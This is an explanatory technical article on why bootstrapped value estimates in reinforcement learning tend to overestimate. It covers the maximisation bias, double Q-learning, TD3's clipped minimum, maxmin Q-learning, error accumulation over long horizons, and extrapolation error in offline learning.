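# Overestimation in Bootstrapped Value Learning and Its Reduction by Long Model Rollouts

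## What is a bootstrapped value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Most of its methods estimate how much reward will follow if the program takes a certain action now. They train this estimate partly on itself, by moving the estimate for the current situation towards the next reward plus the estimate for the situation that follows. Researchers call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. Learning this way is fast and can reuse old data, but the resulting estimates tend to be too high, sometimes vastly so.

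One way to make a bootstrapped value estimate depend less on itself is to learn a model of the environment and add up many steps of predicted reward before using the estimate. For years practitioners mostly kept these predictions short, because a model's predictions drift from reality when it runs on its own output. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) used predictions hundreds of steps long and came close to the leading methods on several standard tasks. Whether long predictions help depends on how large the errors are in the value estimate and in the model.

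### Rewards, returns and values

At every time step, the learning program, called the agent, is in some state. A state is a description of the situation complete enough to predict what can happen next. For a simulated walking robot, the state is roughly the positions and velocities of its joints. The agent takes an action, which for the robot is a set of forces at the joints. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It either always picks the same action in a given state or picks at random with fixed probabilities.

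A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, so the quantity of interest is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

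The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Action a need not be the one π would pick, so comparing Q-values across actions shows where the policy could improve. The true Q-value depends on π, so it changes when the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same. In current methods, a neural network called the critic estimates the Q-value. Below, Q(s, a) without the superscript means the critic's estimate, not the true value.

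### Complete returns or the next guess

The direct way to estimate a value is to run the policy to the end of an episode many times and average the returns. This is the Monte Carlo method. Bootstrapping takes a shortcut through a simple identity: the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. True Q-values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ],

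where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π picks there. Nobody knows the Q^π on the right-hand side, so the method puts the critic's current estimate in its place. The result is the one-step target for evaluating a policy:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by π.

Training moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards y. One such update is a Bellman backup.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who keeps re-estimating how long the drive home will take. When leaving the highway after 20 minutes, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 more, but a slow truck stretches it to 23. The Monte Carlo target for the highway exit is 23 minutes, which can be computed only once the driver is home. The one-step target can be computed as soon as the driver is behind the truck. Getting there from the exit took 10 minutes and the driver now expects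 another 10, so the target is 20. This is closer to 23 than the original estimate of 15, but it is still 3 minutes too low because the remaining drive took 13 minutes instead of the expected 10.

The complete return and the one-step target differ in bias and variance. An estimate's bias is the gap between its average over many fresh random samples and the true value. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. A complete return is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, but every random event up to the end of the episode adds to its variance. The one-step target includes the randomness of only one step, but it is biased whenever the critic is wrong about the next state. In practice, bootstrapping usually leads to faster learning when outcomes are random.

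Complete returns also measure only the policy that produced them, a limitation that matters more here than noise. A log of a robot's runs, however long, contains returns for whatever controller drove the robot at the time, not direct measurements of a new policy to be trained. The one-step target needs only one recorded step (state, action, reward, next state), which any controller may have taken, because the new policy chooses the next action a′ and the critic estimates its value. However, the log may contain no example of a′ in that next state, in which case a′ is an out-of-sample action and the critic's estimate is extrapolation.

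A critic's close fit to a bootstrapped target is weak evidence that its value estimates are right. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports an example from training runs scored on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the target blended the critic's own estimates with the observed reward, the critic soon accounted for nearly all the variance in its target, yet policy training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final observed reward alone made both the training reward and the competition score more stable. The bootstrapped target had been easy to predict because it came partly from the critic itself. Many methods compute the target with a delayed copy of the critic, called a target network, which keeps the target fixed for a while, but the target still depends on the critic's earlier estimates.

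### The maximum, open and hidden

Evaluating a fixed policy is only half the job; the agent also has to find a better one. Q-learning, the classic algorithm for this, replaces the policy's next action with the best-looking one:

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

A bootstrapped value estimate is meant to approximate the optimal value, the highest Q-value that any policy could achieve. But it is calculated using a maximum over estimates, which tends to select those that happen to be too high.

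When there are only a few possible actions, as in a video game, the program finds the maximum by checking them all. Joint forces vary continuously, which makes an exact search infeasible, as *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) explains. The usual solution is a second network, the actor, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as predicting the maximising action. An actor-critic method alternates between two updates. The first moves the critic's estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the actor's output. The second adjusts the actor's parameters to increase Q(s, π(s)).

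That target behaves like an approximate maximum, even though it contains no explicit maximum and has the form of ordinary policy evaluation. The actor has been trained by gradient ascent on the critic's values, so π(s′) is an action the critic rates highly. The maximum is only approximate because gradient ascent finds a local peak, which may not be the highest one. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved under basic assumptions that the actor's update makes the critic's values too high here as well.

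### A wrong value in a chain of three states

A small example shows how an error in one value estimate spreads to others. An episode has three states in a row, with one action in each. Leaving the first state pays 1, leaving the middle one pays 2, and leaving the last pays 5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last state is worth 5, the middle one 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and the first 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85.

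Now suppose the critic's initial value estimate for the last state is 8. A full backup at the middle state gives 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, and a full backup at the first state then gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 9.28.

| State | Reward on leaving | True value | Critic's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6.85 | 9.28 | 2.43 |
| Middle | 2 | 6.50 | 9.20 | 2.70 |
| Last | 5 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 3.00 |

Both rewards in these backups were correct, so the whole error came from the critic's estimate of 8. Each step backwards shrank that error only by the factor γ. A Monte Carlo estimate for the first state would have been 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.85, regardless of the critic's estimates.

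How long the mistake lasts depends on the data. If the agent has recorded a transition out of the last state, a backup there lowers its value from 8 to 5, and further backups correct the values of the middle state and then the first. Otherwise, the last state's value stays at 8, and the critic has zero training error on both of its targets even though all three values are too high.

### Overestimation

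A critic's estimate is too high when it exceeds the true value of the policy that the critic is evaluating. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) formally defines overestimation of an action a in a state s as Q(s, a) > Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the true value under policy π. For Q-learning, π is the policy that always takes the action with the highest current estimate.

Overestimation is measured against a state's value under the current policy, which can be lower than its optimal value. Suppose the last state of the chain has a second action that gives a reward of 12, but the current policy never takes it. The optimal value of the middle state is then 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The critic's estimate of 9.2 is below that, but it is still an overestimate by 2.7 because the current policy earns only 6.5 from the middle state.

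Anyone with access to the environment can test an estimate against this definition by running the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) compared value estimates on Atari games with the discounted returns that the trained agents later collected. They also point out that overestimating every value by the same amount would do little harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. In practice, the overestimation varies across states and actions, which distorts the ranking that the policy follows.

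### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can keep acting can correct some of its overestimates by trying the overvalued actions, receiving less reward than predicted, and lowering their values. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because it learns from a fixed dataset and has no further contact with the environment. Offline learning is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it means an error like the 8 in the chain can realistically go uncorrected. The common defence is explicit conservatism, which means deliberately lowering values or rewards where the data or the model is uncertain.

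Most of the evidence on offline methods comes from one benchmark. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published a collection of datasets, typically of about a million steps each, together with simulators for testing the finished policy. Its best-known tasks ask a simulated body (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) to move forward, and for each body there are several datasets of different quality:

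- "random" holds the behaviour of an untrained policy.
- "medium" comes from a policy whose training stopped early.
- "medium-replay" contains everything recorded on the way to that medium level.
- "medium-expert" mixes expert runs with weaker ones in equal parts.

The benchmark also includes AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze, and Adroit, in which a robotic hand handles objects such as a pen or a hammer.

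D4RL reports a normalised score:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

A random policy thus scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On the locomotion tasks the expert is itself a trained agent, so scores can exceed 100, and Ni and colleagues report 120.7 on one Walker2d dataset. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert, so one point is worth about 124 units of reward. These returns are undiscounted, so they are not on the same scale as a critic's values, which are discounted. The expert's 12,135 over a 1,000-step episode is about 12 per step, and at γ = 0.99 a steady 12 per step has a discounted value near 1,200. A critic that assigns such a policy a value of several thousand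 is overestimating, even though that value is well below the undiscounted return.

The scores somewhat overstate the performance of offline methods. Fu and colleagues set aside separate tasks for tuning, because nobody can tune against the real environment in a truly offline application. Ni and colleagues tune two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They describe this as common practice and say the methods they compare against do it too.

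### A model in place of the guess

A fixed dataset can train a world model as well as a critic. A world model is a network that predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action. The agent can then train on trajectories generated with the model, called rollouts. Starting from a state in the dataset, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the reward and next state. This repeats from each predicted state until the rollout has H steps, where H is its horizon. Rollouts provide rewards for actions that the dataset lacks, but those rewards are predictions, and small errors can compound because each prediction starts from the previous one.

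Researchers usually find out where a model is unreliable by training an ensemble, which is several models fitted to the same data. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is missing, so researchers use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot-machine arms, only one of which is covered by the dataset. Their ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the uncovered arm as for the covered one.

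A target built from an H-step rollout is the discounted sum of the H predicted rewards plus the critic's value at the final state, weighted by γ^H. Ni and colleagues label the rewards in this sum "lower bias" and the critic's term "higher bias", provided the model generalises beyond its data. Longer rollouts shift weight from the critic to the model, so the case for them depends on whether the model's predicted rewards are more accurate than the critic's estimate.

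## Why does taking the maximum over uncertain values give too high an answer?

The maximum in the update tends to make the critic's values too high even when its errors are as often downward as upward.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two is −1 only when both estimates are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so it averages +0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so the target is too high on average.

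The general proof takes two lines. Write Q(a) for the noisy estimate of action a, and E for the average over the noise:

max over b of Q(b) ≥ Q(a) for every action a, so E[max over b of Q(b)] ≥ E[Q(a)] for every a.

Choosing the a with the largest average gives E[max over b of Q(b)] ≥ max over a of E[Q(a)].

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side of the last line is the true maximum. The two sides are equal only if the same action has the highest estimate whatever the noise. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, derive the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions.

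When all actions have equal true values and the critic's estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.56 on average with two actions and 1.54 with ten. The bias shrinks as the gap between the best action and the others grows relative to the errors. With two actions whose true values differ by 1, it is about 0.20, and with a difference of 3 it is below 0.01.

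In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied Q-learning to roulette. The player can walk away, which yields $0, or place one of 170 different $1 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. The true value of a typical bet is therefore −$0.053 if the player then walks away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimate for every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, but a player following these estimates would still never walk away. The errors grew this large because every bet leads back to the same state, so each inflated maximum became part of the targets for later updates.

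### Two bounds on the bias

The first analysis of the problem is Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed m actions with the same true value and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The largest of m independent draws from the interval [0, 1] averages m/(m + 1). Stretching the interval to [−ε, ε] turns this into 2εm/(m + 1) − ε, which equals ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target discounts the next state's value, so its bias is

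γ ε (m − 1)/(m + 1).

This is the largest bias possible under Thrun and Schwartz's error model. The bias is zero if the best action's error range does not overlap with any other's. They expected the bias to be close to the maximum in robot navigation, because many movements lead to about equally good places, and closer to zero in games, because good moves are often few.

Even a small bias can matter on a long path to a goal. Discounting should give states farther from the goal lower values, but if each step adds more overestimation than discounting removes, the farther states get higher values instead. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and a reward of 1 at the goal, Thrun and Schwartz predict that learning will fail for γ above about 0.94 if the bias is at its maximum all along the path. In their simulated navigation task, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of their less successful networks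 often produced values too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later proved a lower bound that assumes neither independence nor any particular error distribution. It applies to a state with at least two actions, all with the same true optimal value V. The critic's errors on these m actions must add up to zero, and their average square must be some number C above zero. Then

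max over a of Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

The maximum must be too high because errors that add up to zero without all being zero must include a positive one. With two actions, the errors are +√C and −√C, so the excess is exactly √C. With ten actions and C = 1, the guaranteed excess is only 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and one is too low by 3. The guarantee weakens with more actions because it must hold even in unusual cases like this one. With independent errors of a fixed size, though, the average bias grows with the number of actions.

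### Errors of any origin are enough

The lower bound holds whatever causes the errors, whether random rewards, a network that is too simple, gaps in the data, or values that lag behind a changing policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this in an example with no randomness. In each state, all ten actions had the same true value. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at some of the states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each one. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true values almost everywhere.

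A degree-six polynomial was not flexible enough to pass through all the points. A degree-nine polynomial passed through them all, but its errors at the unseen states were larger, and so was the overestimation. A more flexible critic therefore does not fix overestimation when the data has gaps.

The assumption that the errors add up to zero matters, because if a critic's estimates are far too low for every action, their maximum can be too low as well. Several of the corrections below rely on this.

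### The same bias without a written maximum

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the bias survives when an actor stands in for the maximum. Their proof compares two small updates to the same policy. One follows the critic's gradient and produces a policy π_c. The other follows the gradient of the true values, which is unknown in practice, and produces π_t. If the steps are small enough, then on average over states

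critic's value of π_c ≥ critic's value of π_t ≥ true value of π_t ≥ true value of π_c.

The first inequality holds because π_c moved in the direction that raises the critic's value fastest. The last holds because π_t did the same for the true value. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not undervalue π_t on average. Together they imply that the critic's value for π_c, the policy the actor produces, is at least as high as its true value. This version of the proof rescales both gradients to the same length; without this rescaling, the result needs slightly stricter conditions.

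Each update may add very little overestimation, but the error can build up over the many updates in training. Fujimoto and colleagues measured clear overestimation in DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard actor-critic method, on the Hopper and Walker2d tasks.

### Choosing with one estimate, valuing with another

An ordinary maximum uses the same estimates to choose an action and to value it, so a lucky error counts twice. Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two value tables, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. When table A is due for an update, the target is

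y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a).

Let a* be the action with the highest estimated value in A. If B is unbiased and independent of A, B's estimate for a* is correct on average, because the error that made a* look good in A doesn't affect B's error.

However, a* may not be the best action. On average, B gives the true value of whichever action A selected, which cannot exceed the true maximum. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is too low on average whenever A might select an inferior action. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors, A selects the worse one 24% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. If all actions are equally good, the double estimate is unbiased. This fits the roulette experiment, where nearly all bets have the same value and double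 Q-learning showed no significant underestimation.

In other tasks, double Q-learning's underestimation can be large. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on a small grid where each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random. The true value of the starting state is about 0.36. Q-learning's estimate was more than 14 too high, and double Q-learning's was more than 7 too low. In Blackjack, double Q-learning's low values made the agent play too defensively, standing instead of drawing another card, so it earned less reward. On the grid, using a small, constant step size reduced Q-learning's error to about 0.1, because the estimates were less noisy and taking their maximum therefore added less upward bias.

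### Double DQN and its successor

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN, the deep Q-network that learns to play Atari games from screen images. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and DQN's existing target network to estimate its value, so it doesn't require training a second critic.

DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped when the overestimation set in. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, even though it used settings tuned for DQN. On Asterix, the score rose from 70% to 180%.

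The two networks are far from independent, though, because one is an old copy of the other. Immediately after each copy they are identical, so Double DQN is then the same as ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues tested how much bias remains on 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward.

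Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions, each estimating the value of actions the other selects. The two learn from separately drawn batches of data but share all network layers except the last. The method reduced overestimation relative to Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and improved performance in 47. Its average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of results, was 31% higher.

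Further separation of the two estimates reduced overestimation more, but scores did not keep improving. With two completely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23%. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own store of experience in an 11-game test, overestimation fell again but performance became much worse. They suggest that each network has to generalise more when the two are trained on separate data.

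Double DQN can also underestimate. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task where the optimal starting value is about 181, Wagenbach and Sabatelli measured an error of +1,459 for DQN and −132 for Double DQN. Whether the remaining bias is upward or downward depends on both the task and the method.

### The lower of two critics

The Double DQN approach does little for actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its delayed copy give nearly the same values, and Fujimoto and colleagues found about as much overestimation as in DDPG. Two actors with two critics, closer to the original double Q-learning, reduced the bias without removing it. Their algorithm TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) instead takes the lower of two critics' values:

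y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

This is known as clipped double Q-learning, but Nagarajan and colleagues point out that it works differently from double Q-learning. Both critics value the same action, learn from the same data and move towards the same target. Taking the minimum of their estimates mainly offsets an upward bias with a downward one.

The size of that downward push depends on how alike the critics are. If their errors are normal with mean μ, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the minimum has an average error of

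μ − σ √((1 − ρ)/π).

Suppose μ = 0.5 and σ = 1. On average, the minimum is too low by 0.06 if the errors are independent, but still too high by 0.32 if their correlation is 0.9. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding condition for underestimation and finds that TD3's critics are only moderately correlated, which makes underestimation more likely. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) also treats underestimation as a side effect of TD3's second critic.

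Fujimoto and colleagues compared the corrections in otherwise identical versions of TD3. The table gives each version's return at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. Ant is a four-legged walking robot.

| Correction | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN style | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Two actors, two critics | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
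| Minimum of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Taking the minimum raised the return almost fivefold on Ant but brought no gain on HalfCheetah, where the differences were no larger than TD3's typical variation between runs.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept the resulting underestimation, arguing that underestimates spread less because the policy chooses overvalued actions and avoids undervalued ones. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can still hold learning back. In its example, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 1.1 per step or leave for a second state that gives 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100.

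Suppose the learner currently values the first state at about 100.16. Staying looks worth about 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving. With errors of up to 1 in either direction, the learner chooses to stay only 62% of the time. The average value of these choices is again 100.16, so the next update changes nothing on average. Double Q-learning has a second such point near 101.16, besides the correct value of 110. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with the minimum of two critics in a slightly modified example. They compare these points to saddle points in optimisation because noise may eventually push the learner away, but progress can be slow.

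### Adjusting the bias with more estimates

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turned the amount of pessimism into a setting. Their method keeps N estimates of every action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then takes the maximum over actions. For m actions of equal true value and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average bias in the target is

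γ ε (1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1, 2, …, m.

With N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula again. As N grows, the bias falls towards −γε. For ten actions, setting γε = 1 gives:

| Number of estimates N | Bias with ten actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | +0.46 |
| 3 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.40 |

With only two actions, two estimates already make the bias slightly negative, so no single N suits every problem. The calculation also holds the size of the errors fixed as N changes. If the same data is split among the N estimates, each gets less and ε grows in proportion to √N.

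Lan and colleagues tested a neural-network version on seven small games, choosing N from 2 to 9 separately for each game. It did at least as well as DQN, Double DQN and a method that averages several estimates. Averaging reduces noise, but the average of several overestimates is still too high. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter therefore combine averaging with an adjustable deduction. When values are stored in a table, this amounts to subtracting the same constant from every action's averaged value before taking the maximum. Thrun and Schwartz proposed a similar deduction in 1993 for cases where the size of the overestimation can be estimated.

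### When overestimation does no harm

Overestimating every value by the same amount does not change the ranking of actions. It also does not affect an actor trained on the critic's gradient, because adding a constant to the critic leaves that gradient unchanged. Uneven overestimation can also be too small to change any important choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the game's value.

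Overestimation can still lead to the wrong choice when it is nearly equal across most actions. In the roulette experiment, the bets' values were within four cents of one another, so the overestimation barely affected their ranking. But walking away ends the game with a known payoff of $0, so its value was not inflated. The overestimation therefore reversed the one comparison that mattered, making betting look better than leaving.

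Overestimation can help an agent that is still exploring. Lan and colleagues built a small example in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left leads to a choice among eight actions with noisy rewards that average either +0.1 or −0.1. When the average was +0.1, overestimation drew the agent left, which was correct, and Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When the average was −0.1, every method found the best policy, but double Q-learning was the fastest.

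Overestimation can help an agent explore, but this depends on luck, because the noisiest actions are not always the best ones. Deliberate exploration methods instead add a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that overestimation appears only after an update, when the value already seems settled.

The benefit also requires further contact with the environment, which offline reinforcement learning rules out.

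## How does bootstrapping spread the error, and when does it grow without limit?

The maximum often adds only a small bias to each target, but trained critics can overestimate values enormously, in large part because bootstrapping adds up the biases of all the targets along a path.

### How one-step errors add up

A critic's one-step error is the amount by which its value exceeds its own target:

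e(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by π.

The value error is Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a), which is positive when the critic overestimates. True values satisfy the Bellman equation, so writing Q as Q^π + Δ in the line above leaves

e(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′).

The value error is therefore the one-step error plus γ times the next value error. Repeating this substitution gives

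Δ(s₀, a₀) = average of [ e₀ + γ e₁ + γ² e₂ + … ],

where e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the one-step errors along a path that starts with a₀ and then follows π. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove an equivalent statement. It is exact for any critic at any point in training. In the earlier chain of three states, the one-step errors were 0, 0 and 3, and 0.81 × 3 is the 2.43 by which the first state's value was too high.

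If every one-step error equals b, their discounted sum is b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ), or 100b at γ = 0.99. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, taking the maximum over five equally good actions with errors of up to 0.1 adds at most 0.066 to each target at γ = 0.99. Over a long enough path, these additions can accumulate to up to 6.6.

One-step errors with random signs partly cancel. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting value error for a chain without discounting. Suppose each one-step error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and errors at different steps are unrelated. Their variances add, so with n steps left the value error has variance nσ² and a typical size of σ√n. The table compares this with the case where all errors have the same sign, for one-step errors of size 1.

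| Steps left | Same sign, no discount | Random sign, no discount | Same sign, γ = 0.99 | Random sign, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 63 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 7.1 |

Discounting limits the growth to roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps, but long tasks need a γ closer to 1. Xu and colleagues use γ = 0.9999 for robotics tasks of up to 5,000 steps. With this γ, a constant one-step error could grow almost 4,000-fold over a 5,000-step episode.

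One-step errors can easily share the same sign. Because the policy tends to choose actions with high estimates, these errors can average zero over all actions and still be mostly positive along its path. Xu and colleagues give another example, in which training shrinks a critic's values slightly towards zero. If all rewards are negative, this makes every one-step error positive.

### Why a small training loss proves little

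The training loss is the average squared one-step error, so it does not show how the errors add up. Under Xu and colleagues' random-sign assumptions, the typical value error at the start of an H-step chain is √(H × loss). With a loss of 0.01 and a chain of 4,096 steps, the typical error is 6.4. If every one-step error were +0.1, the loss would still be 0.01, but the value error would be about 410.

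The loss can even rank critics wrongly. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two critics that are equally far from the truth: one whose values are all exactly 1 too high, and one whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. At γ = 0.99, the first critic's one-step errors are only 0.01, because the same bias appears in its value and its target and nearly cancels. The second critic's one-step errors have size 1, so its squared loss is 10,000 times larger. At this γ, an average one-step error of size 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

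Fujimoto and colleagues also tested this on standard simulated tasks, using a million steps recorded by the policy under evaluation. One method minimised the one-step error directly, so it could adjust both the current and next values to make them consistent. Another held the target fixed during each update, as most current methods do. The direct method had a lower one-step error but a higher value error. This mismatch between the two errors was worse when a different policy had collected the data.

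The loss also omits one-step errors, however large, on any part of the policy's path that is missing from the dataset. This is how the critic in the three-state chain could have zero training error.

### A combination lock with up to 4,096 states

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors accumulate like this in practice. Their task is a combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives an undiscounted reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. The correct actions are chosen at random when the lock is created, so the network has to memorise all H of them. Along the correct path, the true value is minus the number of steps left.

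Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN on locks with H from 256 to 4,096. One used one-step targets, and the other added up 64 recorded rewards before using the critic's value. At H = 4,096, the second version therefore needs 64 backups instead of 4,096 to carry the value at the goal back to the start. Each version was trained on a dataset that suited it and covered the whole lock evenly.

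The success rate of one-step learning fell faster than the other version's as the lock grew longer. Both versions had similar one-step errors, but the one-step version's value errors were much larger and increased with distance from the goal, as expected if downstream errors add up.

Park and colleagues then tried to fix one-step learning with larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network. These changes did little or nothing to improve the success rate or the value errors, whereas the 64-step version did much better with the default network. They say a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed, but expect this to take too much computation.

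Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a modified version of the lock. Between H = 512 and H = 4,096, the error of one-step learning grew roughly a thousandfold. If the one-step errors had stayed the same size, a chain eight times as long would have raised the error about threefold with random signs, or eightfold if the signs were all the same. The one-step errors therefore probably grew too. Part of the cause may be unfinished learning, because each one-step update moves value information back by only one transition. The 64-step targets avoided this growth on clean data but failed once the recorded actions included mistakes.

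These locks isolate the effect of length because the data had none of the many gaps that a critic has to fill by extrapolation in ordinary offline datasets.

### Out-of-sample actions

In offline learning, a value that is too high at an action nobody recorded can spread to the recorded ones:

1. A training step takes a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), and the actor supplies an out-of-sample action a′ for the next state.
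2. The critic's extrapolation may be too high for some such actions and too low for others, but the actor favours those with the highest values.
3. The backup adds γ times the excess to the value of the recorded action a. Later backups pass it on to earlier states.
4. No target trains the value of a′ directly and the agent never tries a′, so the excess remains.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave an early account of this problem and named it extrapolation error. They trained DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier, on three fixed datasets for Hopper:

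- The "final buffer" held everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety.
- In the "concurrent" test, a second agent learned from the first agent's experience while the first was still collecting it.
- The "imitation" dataset held a million steps from a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn.

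The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that acted in the environment had stable values, while the other did worse in every trial. Only the first agent could test its own overestimates and correct them.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern when they trained soft actor-critic, another standard method, on expert data for HalfCheetah. The policy earned negative returns, while the critic's values were positive and so large that they plot them on a logarithmic scale. Adding more expert data did not fix this, so the failure was not ordinary overfitting to a small dataset. The additional data still contains little information about what happens after actions the expert avoids.

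Standard methods without any offline correction often did well on data from a random policy, even though they failed on near-optimal data. Random data includes every kind of action, so the critic has little to extrapolate. Broad coverage of the action range can therefore matter more than the quality of the recorded behaviour.

Value estimates and performance are also linked when the agent chooses from a small set of discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on fixed datasets from Atari games and found that the best-performing methods also had stable value estimates.

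### How shared weights cause divergence

Extrapolation alone does not explain values that grow without limit. If the critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, an entry without data keeps its initial value. Backups can spread that entry's error to other entries, but each backup shrinks it by a factor of γ. But in a neural network, all values depend on the same weights, so training on a recorded action also changes the values of actions not in the data.

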